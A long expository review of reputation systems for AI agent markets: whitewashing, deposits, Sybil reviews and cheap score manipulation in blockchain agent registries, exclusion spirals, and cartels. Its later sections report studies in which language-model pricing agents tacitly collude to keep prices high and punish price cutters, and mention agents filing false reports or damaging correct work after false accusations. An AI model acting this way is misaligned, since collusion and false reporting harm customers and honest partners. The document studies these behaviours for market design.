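More business makes honesty more attractive to the more patient agent (β = 0.95) but makes theft more attractive to the less patient one, which steals once x exceeds about 0.45. The effect depends on whether θ is larger than f / (1 − β), that is, whether one theft brings more than all the fees from the same business. Here a theft is worth about 12 periods of fees, while the patient agent values all its fees at 20 periods' worth and the less patient agent at ten. A client that gives its largest job to the seller with the best reputation may therefore be choosing the seller with the strongest incentive to steal and leave.

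This simple case probably overstates the loss from starting again, because the cheat never regains its business under the new name. Suppose instead that it earns nothing for a while and then regains all its old business. Theft would then be profitable even for the patient agent with one unit of business, unless the time without earnings lasted at least 15 periods.

Starting over under a new name can be worse for a cheat than keeping its old name with a damaged reputation. In the full simulations, cheating was generally worthwhile at fewer reputation levels when a cheat had to start over than when it could keep its old name. A market that only adds a bad review to a long record may therefore deter cheating less than one that forces a cheat to start over.

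### Deposits

A deposit directly reduces the gain from theft, because an agent that cheats forfeits it. Suppose the less patient seller, with 0.8 units of business, must deposit 30% of that amount, and tying up the money costs 3% of the deposit per period. The value of stealing then falls from 0.52 to 0.27, and the value of honest work falls from 0.48 to 0.41. The seller stays honest but loses 15% of its fees.

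A deposit of about 8% would have been enough here and would have cost only 4% of the fees. But whoever sets the deposit doesn't know how patient each agent is, so the cautious choice is a larger one. Gatta and colleagues also prove that a larger deposit never raises the quality that consistently honest agents choose, and may lower it. Additional business is less profitable when it requires a larger deposit, so agents have less reason to attract it with good work.

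*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests requiring larger deposits from agents without a record, or restricting them at first to tasks where they can do little harm. It does not settle how large the deposits or how strict the restrictions should be. A larger deposit for newcomers is another form of dues, and it is hardest on honest operators with little money. Deposits also bring back the need for a judge, because someone must decide that an agent has cheated before taking its money.

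### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agent identities and reviews, which run on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls). Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator can review it without showing that they hired it. An identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a cheat might buy an identity with a good record.

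*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all registrations and reviews on three blockchains from the launch in late January 2026 to 13 May, including 173,473 registrations. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
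| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

These percentages are based on whether an agent's registration file declared a service, not whether the service worked, although the study's abstract calls the listed services live. The share of working agents may therefore be even lower. Owners may have made some of the empty registrations to reserve names for later, but they rarely set up an agent if they hadn't done so within a day of registering it.

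Manipulating a score is cheap. The median agent needed only one top rating to lift its average above 90, and posting it cost only the network fee. A single review can also ruin a score, because the registry averages whatever numbers reviewers enter, with practically no limit on their size. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

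The standard's specification warns against averaging all reviews and calls for clients to choose which reviewers they trust. It relies on systems for rating reviewers, but those systems didn't exist yet when Xiong and colleagues wrote.

Most agents also had little business for a cheat to take. On Base, agents with payments that the researchers could trace to them had received a median of only $0.70, though that is 259 times the cost of manipulating a score. The study didn't test whether manipulated scores had cost any client money.

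### Who counts as a fake reviewer?

A blockchain account needs some currency to pay network fees, and the ledger shows which account sent it the first amount. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funder, then that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money led back to a common source, including across blockchains. They left out sources that were smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

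Reviewers who share a source of money may still have different owners. Exchanges often pay many customers from one wallet, so two strangers who bought currency at the same exchange can have the same first funder. As described, the method excludes smart contracts but not exchange wallets. A platform that gives its users some currency to start with could also make them look like one person. Platforms do set up accounts for others. One account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses.

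Reviews with proof of payment raise a similar doubt. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as for reviews without proof. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worthless because the registry never verifies them. Yet 669 reviews included a payment code that could be traced to an actual payment, and all but one of these payments went into the same escrow contract. The reviewers may have copied other people's codes or paid themselves, but some may have been real clients whom the test wrongly flagged.

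The method also misses fakes when an operator funds each account from a different source or through a smart contract. On Base, the researchers found one operator that had used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again.

That pattern is much stronger evidence of a common owner than shared funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews, nearly three-quarters of which gave a score of exactly 70. Automated reviewing was thus common on these two blockchains, though the exact percentages are uncertain. The 59.2% figure for BNB Smart Chain represents only 45 reviewers.

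Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. On Ethereum, the increase was largest (15.9 points) among agents with a valid file and a listed service, the ones clients were most likely to hire.

### Ratings based on payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by who pays them, because paying someone else costs real money, while fake reviews cost almost nothing. The researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of these payments, so they have an interest in showing that payment records are useful.

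When a buyer, A, already buys from a seller, P, Anduin finds P's other clients and looks at which other sellers they pay. A new seller scores well if large payments connect it to A through such chains of clients and sellers. A cheat can create a thousand fake clients and have them pay its own shop, because it gets the money back. But those clients count only if they also pay P, and the cheat doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake seller's score can't exceed what its owner has spent at sellers outside the owner's control, however many identities the owner creates.

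The test of Anduin covered 813 buyers who went on to try an established seller that was new to them. The version whose attack cost was also measured ranked the buyer's actual choice first in 22.8% of cases. Ranking sellers by their number of clients did so in 3.7% of cases, and a simpler rule than Anduin, which counts only clients who share a seller with the buyer, did so in 23.2%. Anduin's advantage over this simpler rule is therefore its resistance to attack. An attacker would have to spend $358 to take first place for all 813 buyers under the simpler rule and $8,259 under Anduin, which is a fifth of what those buyers had spent in 90 days.

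Whether this deters a cheat depends on how much it can steal. Ranking first for the largest buyer alone would cost $291, and that buyer had spent $12,612. The calculation also treats the money paid to real sellers as lost, although the cheat gets their services and may have some use for them.

The proof assumes that no honest client has ever paid the cheat. It therefore does not cover an agent that works well for months and then steals, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues, because that agent earned its score with real sales. Payments also show only that clients bought something, not that they were satisfied. Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction, and Anduin predicted choices best (25.5%) when it counted the days on which a client had paid a seller.

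Anduin involves little central authority, because nobody has to approve agents or judge their work. But it can't rate any seller for a buyer that has never bought anything. Ramji and colleagues suggest that such buyers start with curated lists, which would give whoever draws up the lists considerable influence over which sellers new buyers choose.

### Limits on what a client can lose

Zhang and colleagues' proposed system, AgentValve, limits the damage a cheat can do instead of trying to identify the cheat. Agents extend trust to each other in fixed amounts of money. Agent A's payment to agent B goes through only if chains of trust between them have enough unused capacity, and the system reserves that capacity until A reports on the work. A good report frees the capacity and creates direct trust from A to B, while a bad report destroys the capacity.

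Suppose honest agents have two links, worth 10 each, to a cheat's group of identities. Every payment to the group has to use one of those links, so honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any moment, whether the group has four identities or 10,000.

The limit caps losses at any one moment, not total losses over time. A cheat that first does good work gains more trust and can steal more later. If clients don't report a fraud before the deadline, the cheat can reuse the same capacity, which is a serious gap for work whose defects appear late. A malicious client can also destroy other agents' trust with false complaints, but it first has to pay honest sellers, and the damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of those payments.

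Every new seller, honest or not, pays a fee it can't recover to get its first link. A fee of 5 buys trust worth 5, so a cheat whose victims complain can't steal more than 5 through that link.

The system may be hard to use while the market is small. In a network that Zhang and colleagues built from real Ethereum payments, 44% of test payments had no route with enough trust, and only half went through under the most generous settings they report. In larger and denser simulated networks, nearly all payments could go through. Processing even the simplest payment on Ethereum would cost $0.04 to $0.21, which is more than the median payment of one cent in the data behind Anduin.

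AgentValve brings back more authority than Anduin does. All trust begins with a set of agents called TrustRoots, which are assumed to be honest. They don't judge anyone's work, but whoever selects them and sets their budgets controls how newcomers enter the market.

### Escrow and legal identity

Escrow makes a new name less useful, because a cheat that doesn't deliver never receives the payment. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, the client pays into a contract, the seller submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the seller or back to the client. The evaluator has to be able to judge the work, and its name may be as easy to replace as the seller's. It also has to be paid, and Ramji and colleagues note that minimum amounts of about $1 make such services impractical for payments of a cent.

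Escrow restores central oversight because an evaluator judges conduct and can withhold money, although each decision covers only one deal. If most deals pass through the same service, as most of the traceable payments behind reviews on Base did, its operator could gain much wider power.

Tying each agent to a legal person makes whitewashing much harder. Clients could avoid every agent that a dishonest operator runs, and victims could sue. A verified identity doesn't show how good the work is, as Ramji and colleagues point out, but it would make a bad record harder to escape. Operators could still set up new companies, so the deterrent would depend on how much a new company costs and whether clients can find out who owns it.

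Legal identity relies more on central authority than the other defences do. Someone has to check documents and link agents to their owners, and courts have to enforce judgments. The identifier commitments that Friedman and Resnick considered would need less central authority. An issuer would give each participant a single permanent pseudonym for a particular market, and clients wouldn't need to know who was behind it. The issuer would control entry, but clients would still decide whom to avoid.

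## When does avoiding bad partners shut out good ones?

Permanent names and verified owners make a bad record hard to escape, even for an honest agent whose record is wrong. Clients that avoid the agent also stop giving it the work that would show they were mistaken. In an exclusion spiral, being avoided makes an agent look worse or do worse, so others avoid it even more. This can happen even if every client chooses sensibly given the information it has.

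### Why the pool looks worse than the market

Newcomers can look suspicious merely because clients meet them in the matching pool. Suppose one agent in ten is a defector. Pairs of cooperators last 20 rounds on average, and any pair that includes a defector lasts two. Cooperators then spend most of their time in relationships, while defectors keep returning to the pool and are overrepresented there.

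Let q be the defectors' share of the agents entering new pairs. A cooperator that enters a pair stays for 20 rounds with probability 1 − q and for two rounds with probability q, which averages 20 − 18q. A defector stays for two. The number of agents of each type is proportional to how many enter pairs each round, multiplied by how long they stay. Since there are nine cooperators for every defector,

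(1 − q)(20 − 18q) / (2q) = 9.

The solution is q ≈ 0.41. Although 90% of agents are honest, a client that takes a partner from the pool has a 41% chance of getting a defector. The longer honest agents keep each other, the worse the pool becomes:

| Average length of a pair of cooperators | Defectors' share of new partners |
|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 10% |
| 5 rounds | 20% |
| 20 rounds | 41% |
| 100 rounds | 66% |

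Clients should therefore be careful with newcomers. If a client gains 2 from an honest one-off job, and one newcomer in ten is a cheat, the job is worth offering as long as the client would lose less than 18 if cheated. If 41% of newcomers are cheats, the limit falls to 2.9, so newcomers get only small jobs. Having many cheats among the newcomers helps to deter cheating, as in Ghosh and Ray's model, but it also harms honest newcomers.

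The pool can also spoil an honest agent's record. Suppose clients can see whether an agent's last relationship was short, and relationships are short only when they include a defector. An honest newcomer has a 41% chance that its first partner will be a defector. Defectors make up 63% of the agents whose last relationship was short. If agents with good records refuse to deal with this group, its honest members can pair only within it. Their chance of meeting another defector initially rises from 41% to 63%, and another short relationship makes them look even worse.

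### After one false report

A false report can do lasting damage to an agent if it keeps the agent from getting work that would correct the report. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service through which AI agents rate tools, data sources and each other. Cairn gives each agent a score from 0 to 1 and a confidence level that depends on how much recent evidence supports the score. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero.

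Chard and colleagues simulated three ways of choosing partners: at random, in proportion to their scores, and only among agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2. They used F1 to measure how well the ratings identified agents that always gave wrong answers. F1 is 1 when a test finds every such agent and flags no others. It was 1.00 with random choice, 0.94 with choice in proportion to scores, and 0.07 with the strict filter. Under the filter, suspect agents got no more work, so there was no new evidence about them.

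The experiment measured how many bad agents escaped detection, but not how many good ones lost work. Under Cairn's formula, with the service's standard settings, one false rating of zero would lower an honest newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.458. One good rating would then let it pass the filter, but no client that uses the filter will give it the job it needs to earn that rating.

Waiting doesn't help the agent either. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so its score climbs toward 0.5 without reaching it, and confidence in that score falls toward zero. The filter would exclude the agent forever, even though the record against it fades. If clients instead chose in proportion to scores, the agent's chance of getting a job would be only 8% lower than an unrated agent's.

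False reports can also come in large numbers. In the simulation, some agents gave everyone else the lowest rating. They did almost no harm to honest agents as long as they were a minority, but as their share approached half, the system wrongly flagged nearly all honest agents.

### When a bad reputation spreads

Some communities judge an agent partly by whom it deals with. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares four rules for judging an agent that has helped or refused to help another agent. The last column gives the share of encounters in which agents helped, in a simulation where b was five times c, all agents held the same opinions and errors were rare.

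| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | 75% |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | 96% |

Under shunning, an agent that meets one with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, whatever it does. Suppose nobody cheats. Each round, every agent meets one random agent, helps it if it has a good reputation, and refuses if it doesn't. One act of help in a hundred is mistakenly recorded as a refusal. The share of agents with good reputations then falls by 1% a round. After 69 rounds, half of these honest agents have bad reputations, and eventually almost all do. Under simple standing or stern judging, about 99% have good reputations throughout.

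Image scoring leads to the same decline if agents behave this way. But under image scoring, an agent can protect its reputation by helping the badly regarded partner, an option it doesn't have under shunning.

Stern judging produced the most cooperation, but it discourages second chances. A client that hires an outcast damages its own reputation, whereas under simple standing it risks only the job. Stern judging also depends on agents agreeing about who is bad. If A helps C because A thinks well of C, an observer who thinks badly of C will think badly of A too. When agents in the simulation held private opinions, the language model whose judgments were closest to stern judging produced almost no cooperation. Models close to image scoring did better because they ignored the recipient's reputation and so had less to disagree about.

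To find out which rules language models apply, Pires and colleagues gave 21 of them 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. They disagreed about encounters with bad people, but most approved of helping them, which puts their judgments between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B leaned partly toward shunning, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. In most model families, later versions moved toward simple standing, under which an honest agent keeps its good reputation whether it helps an outcast or refuses.

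Nearly all the models also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, which shouldn't matter. Telling the models to maximize cooperation could backfire. When Pires and colleagues did so, the models moved toward image scoring, which did worse than simple standing when everyone shared the same opinions.

In group work, honest agents can also lose out when another member is bad. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies three-player games in which each player can contribute to a common pool. Under the rules that best sustained cooperation, good players contributed when both partners were good and stopped when one was bad. This keeps free riders from spreading, but the other good player in the group also loses a contribution.

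Of the 128 best rules that Wei and colleagues found, 12 had a tipping point. If too few players had good reputations at the start, the population slid into a state where almost everyone had a bad reputation, and it stayed there. This happened under rules that made it hard or impossible for players to regain a good reputation. The trap disappeared if observers' harsh mistakes were not much more common than their lenient ones.

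GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly judged these group games by something close to image scoring. Wei and colleagues consider this too forgiving toward free riders, but it also judges honest players harshly when they refuse to help free riders.

### When an agent has nothing left to lose

Exclusion can also turn an honest agent into a cheat. Suppose B has a bad record and a client gives it one trial job. Careful work reduces B's payoff from that job by 1. With δ = 0.8, a lasting relationship would bring four more rounds on average, worth 8 to B, so careful work is worthwhile if it gives B at least a one-in-eight chance of such a relationship. If clients will drop B whatever it does, B does better to take the money and skip the check, which will seem to clients to confirm their low opinion of it.

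Research on people supports this reasoning. *The Dark(er) Side of Ostracizing Wrongdoers* (Meral, Heerdink and van Kleef, 2025) reviews studies of teams that shut out members for misconduct. In economic games, excluded players stole less or contributed more after being allowed back. In other studies, rejected people conformed more if doing so could get them accepted again. But workplace surveys and experiments link exclusion to more cheating and sabotage, and one 12-week study found that mistreatment and misconduct each led to more of the other.

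Meral and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to reform when they expect the group to take them back and when they care about belonging to it. People react partly out of resentment, which a software agent may not share, but the prospect of being taken back gives both an incentive to reform.

### Sorting by wealth and ability

An agent without a bad record can still lose partners if it has less to offer. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* with 336 people in 42 groups of eight. Each person had either 75 or 25 units to spend per round, and the experimenters multiplied that person's contributions by either 1.7 or 1.3. Each group had two people with each of the four combinations of units and multiplier. The two members of a pair split their multiplied contributions equally.

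In half the groups, the software assigned partners so that everyone met each type equally often over 24 rounds. In the other half, people ranked the types they wanted to play with, and the software paired them by mutual preference as far as possible.

| | Assigned partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the richest, most productive type met its own type | 25% | 73% |
| Rounds in which the poorest, least productive type met its own type | 25% | 67% |
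| Richest type's share of earnings | 33.6% | 51.8% |
| Poorest type's share of earnings | 20.2% | 9.0% |
| Inequality of earnings between types (Gini index) | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Partner choice raised cooperation. When the software assigned partners, contributions fell over time, but when people chose their own, contributions held fairly steady at about 61% of what they had. But total earnings were not measurably higher, so the richest type's gain came largely at the expense of others. Members of the poorest type ended up together because nobody else wanted them as partners, and they made their own type their first choice in only 17% of rounds.

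Behaving well didn't protect the poorest people from being shut out. One who contributed everything gave a partner 16.25 units, which someone of the richest type could match by contributing about a quarter of their units. An honest AI agent with a small budget or a weak model could be shut out for the same reason.

The experiment probably overstates the effect for markets with good records. People could choose only among types and knew nothing about individuals' past behavior, so a poor but reliable partner had no way to stand out. Cooperation also varied more than the average suggests. With partner choice, contributions rose over time in the five groups recruited through an online platform and fell in the 16 recruited through a university.

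### When every client makes the same mistake

An honest agent that one client wrongly rejects can normally try another, but this helps little if the second client runs on the same model or on one that makes similar mistakes. The evidence for this comes mainly from hiring, where software already screens people for many employers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing better models may not make their judgments more independent.

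In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked them at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable, so error doesn't explain the whole gap.

Similar judgments also benefit some applicants. When each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. Agreement hurts the people whom every firm ranks near the bottom.

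Real hiring data show a smaller effect than the simulation. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same screening company. The company's software scored people on how they played online games. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. If the ten decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42%, about one applicant in 6,000 would have got ten negative recommendations.

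Part of the reason is that the company kept each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant many times. Bommasani and colleagues also had the software score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. Even so, applicants would have needed 25 applications to be almost sure of one positive recommendation, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

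Training may make language models more alike. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between job applicants before and after the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The share of applicants that the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The later training made the models better at matching skills to jobs, which explains much of the agreement, but it also made them less likely to pick older applicants. After it, the share consistently rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

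### How often do AI agents shut out honest partners?

There is little direct evidence of wrongful or lasting exclusion among AI agents. In the gossip experiments described earlier, language-model agents isolated real defectors, and Zhu and colleagues recorded one agent that falsely reported a donor. Neither finding shows how long an honest agent stays shut out after a false report. An experimenter could measure this by planting a false report about an honest agent and counting the rounds until others deal with it again.

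Related findings suggest that avoiding bad partners can shut out good ones. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that after a large loss from a risky option, models rarely chose that option on the next try. *AMEL* (2026), which asked models whether pieces of code were ready for use, found that a history of negative answers influenced later answers more than a history of positive ones. The negative history mainly strengthened doubts that a model already had. The models in these studies were judging options or code, and they may treat partners differently.

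Other evidence points the opposite way. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested treated strangers better than partners that had just cooperated, and were not suspicious enough of newcomers to shut them out. But in 58% of cases, the reasons they gave in the reputation games mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions.

### Letting agents back in

The simplest remedy is to forgive an occasional bad report. Suppose clients wrongly report an honest agent after one job in 20, and always report a cheat. The table shows what happens if the market excludes agents after one, two or three bad reports:

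| Bad reports before exclusion | Honest agents excluded within 20 jobs | What a persistent cheat takes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 3 |
| 2 | 26% | 6 |
| 3 | 8% | 9 |

Each extra chance keeps many honest agents from being shut out, but it also lets every cheater exploit another partner. An agent that knows how many offenses are tolerated could cheat that many times and then behave honestly. Forgiveness is therefore most useful when honest agents often get bad reports by mistake and a single fraud does little damage.

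Expiring records shorten each exclusion rather than reduce the number of exclusions. Suppose exclusion lasts only three rounds, honest agents still suffer it after one job in 20, and clients catch a cheat only one time in four. An honest agent then earns 40 in every 23 rounds, or 1.74 a round, while a cheat earns 12 in every seven, or 1.71. Honesty earns more even with this short suspension, so clients can deter agents that respond to incentives without excluding anyone forever.

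However, an agent that cheats regardless will be back every seven rounds. Flagged agents in Chard and colleagues' simulation returned to use as the evidence against them faded, then failed someone again and got a new flag. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, warns that fast expiry can also strip honest but less active members of hard-earned reputations.

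As the strict filter shows, expiry may not help unless some client is willing to try the agent again. Clients could reserve a small share of their jobs for agents with poor records or none. If a client gives one job in 20 to an agent from the pool with 41% defectors, it expects to earn about 0.77 from that job instead of the 2 it would earn with a regular partner, which lowers its total earnings by about 3%. But the client bears the whole loss, while every other client can use the resulting report, so each would rather let others try these agents.

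Trial tasks make such experiments less risky, but they mainly reveal ability. If the trial is a tenth of the usual size, a dishonest agent can pass it by doing 0.1 worth of honest work, then take 3 by cheating on the first full job. Trials therefore help an agent that clients wrongly think incompetent more than one they wrongly think dishonest.

An agent could also appeal against a false report, if it kept evidence of its work and is willing to defend it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that language-model agents damaged correct work in response to false accusations. An agent that accepts the blame won't appeal, and the damage it does while "fixing" the work makes the accusation look true. Appeals also need someone to judge the case, as deposits and escrow do.

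Penalties for false accusers would reduce the need for appeals. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) examines systems that check reports and lower trust in a reporter after a false one. If a true report restores as much trust as a false one destroys, an agent can file two false reports for every true one and still keep a positive reputation. Tripling the trust lost for each false report lowers such an agent's standing, but only to a certain level. In the version that works best, each further false report is harder to make up for than the last, so an agent that keeps mixing true and false reports eventually loses its influence.

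## When do selective partners become a collusive club?

Honest agents can lose their partners by mistake, but a group may also shut them out on purpose. The threat of exclusion enforces whatever the group rewards. It enforces careful work if members drop anyone who does careless work, and high prices if they drop anyone who charges less than they do.

### How exclusion supports a cartel

Suppose ten agents check records for outside customers. Each round, every agent serves one customer of its own and another referred by an agent that lacks the time or the right tools. A careful check costs 1 and is worth 4 to the customer. Competition would bring the price close to 1, but all ten agents charge 3, so each makes a profit of 2 on its own customer and 2 on the referred one.

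The agents stop referring work to any member that skips a check on a referred job or charges less than 3. A member has an 80% chance of still being in the market next round, so it can expect four more rounds, and losing its referrals costs it 8.

If agent B skips a check, it saves 1 and loses 8. If it cuts its price to 2 for its own customers and attracts three more, it earns 4 instead of 2. The others match its price in the next round and the extra customers leave, so B gains 2 once and still loses 8. The threat of losing 8 helps customers by keeping B careful, but it also keeps B's price high, which costs them up to 2 a job.

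Members may find it harder to keep up a boycott of a price-cutter than of a careless agent. A member that stops sending jobs to a careless agent protects its own customers. But a member that boycotts a price-cutter gives up a partner whose work is still good, so it would rather leave the boycott to others. A cartel may therefore also have to exclude members that keep dealing with the price-cutter, much as agents under stern judging lose their good reputation by helping an agent with a bad one.

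Barry, Hatfield and colleagues (2023), in *Not from Concentrate*, describe industries in which rivals depend on each other. Estate agents compete for sellers but need other agents to bring buyers. Banks compete to manage a company's initial public offering, and the winner then divides the work with its rivals. Barry and colleagues argue that having many small firms can make collusion easier in these industries, because small firms depend more on their rivals and suffer more from exclusion. Economists usually expect many small firms to make collusion harder.

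From 2001 to 2016, banks charged exactly 7% for more than 96% of midsized share offerings in the United States, while banks elsewhere charged less and varied their fees more. Such uniform fees are suspicious, but they don't show that banks punished rivals for charging less, and researchers disagree about whether this market is collusive.

### Telling a club from an honest network

Three questions help to separate a network that keeps its members honest from a collusive club:

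| Question | Honest network | Collusive club |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of the rules? | Members that cheat | Customers and excluded rivals |
| Can outsiders join on merit? | Yes, perhaps after a trial | No, or only if they charge the club's prices |
| What do members punish? | Cheating customers or partners | Serving customers better or more cheaply |

The behavior that members punish is usually the best evidence of whether a group is colluding. Exclusion is weaker evidence, because outsiders may also fail to get into an honest network if clients are wary of newcomers or have heard a false report. A group can be both an honest network and a collusive club, like the ten agents in the example, so the questions apply to each rule separately.

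The classic example of a closed network that enforced honesty is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could easily lie about the sale price. The economist Avner Greif argues in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that Maghribis hired each other as overseas agents, and that all of them refused to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them. On his account, an honest outsider could not join the network on merit.

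Greif's theory also explains why merchants would boycott an agent who had never harmed them. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. The same incentive can sustain a boycott of a price-cutter. Once most members have dropped B, B has less reason to be careful with jobs from the rest.

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), the economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argue against Greif that the Maghribis used courts and other legal means to enforce contracts, and that none of his examples shows a coalition that punished cheats collectively. Greif replied that the surviving letters contain evidence of collective punishment and that courts played a minor role. The Maghribis illustrate how such a network could work, but this dispute makes them weak evidence that one succeeded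 without courts.

### Group boycotts in competition law

The FTC, a US agency that enforces competition law, advises that any company may refuse on its own to deal with another. But competitors that agree with each other to refuse may be running an illegal boycott, especially if together they have market power. A purchasing manager may drop a supplier who always delivers late, even after hearing that other companies have done so. By the same logic, A may leave B after reading other clients' complaints, as long as A hasn't agreed with its competitors to leave.

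Boycotts of price-cutters are especially likely to be illegal. The FTC took action against a toy retailer that had persuaded several manufacturers not to supply low-priced stores with their full range. These limits made it harder for customers to compare prices.

A group may still expel a member for legitimate reasons. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers broke antitrust law when it expelled a member without explanation or hearing. The retailer could still buy at the same prices as members but lost its share of the profits, about $10,000 in its last year as a member.

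Courts treat some boycotts as illegal per se, which means they presume harm to competition without examining the actual effects. The Court declined to do so here. It held that a cooperative needs rules to function, and that courts should presume an expulsion is harmful only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something competitors need. Otherwise, they should examine its actual effects. A small referral group could therefore probably expel a careless agent, while a group that controlled the main directory of agents would face a stricter test.

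The case also shows how hard it can be to find out what a group is punishing. The retailer said the cooperative objected to its wholesale business, while the cooperative said the retailer had failed to report a change of ownership. The minutes of the directors' meeting didn't settle the matter.

Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, argues that courts should not presume coordinated boycotts illegal when merchants use them to maintain honest trade. Such boycotts can punish misconduct that the courts can't. But this argument doesn't apply to a group that uses a boycott to keep prices up.

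### Do AI agents collude on prices?

Most experiments on collusion between AI agents involve sellers that set prices and cannot exclude each other. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents that sold competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for itself to use later. The agents could not exchange messages, and their prompts set the goal of maximizing long-run profit without mentioning collusion.

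Prices settled above the competitive level with both prompts tested. Agents whose prompt stressed profit earned almost as much as a monopolist would, while those told that lower prices bring more sales charged less. The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged substantially more. They found similar pricing with the newer GPT-5.2.

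Agents colluded in different ways in other experiments. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the markets between them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an auction experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. This is relevant to agents that refer work to one another, because they would have to exchange messages to do so.

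How developers set up an agent also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every period could keep prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries and only occasionally revised their mix of prices moved toward competitive prices.

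High prices can come from an enforced cartel or from sellers who are bad at setting prices. To tell which, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, made one agent in the copy cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original. In an enforced cartel, the rival cuts its own price by more than its immediate profit would justify, and the first agent ends up worse off.

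Of nine pricing agents given instructions but no special training, only the one running GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched each cut in full, while a seller maximizing only current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated.

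Tran and Yu also trained small models against scripted rivals. Some models faced a rival that copied their last price, and others faced one that often undercut them. In the main comparison, both groups charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit when they played against copies of themselves. The models trained against the copying rival ignored price cuts, so undercutting them was profitable. Those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Prices and profits alone would not have revealed this difference.

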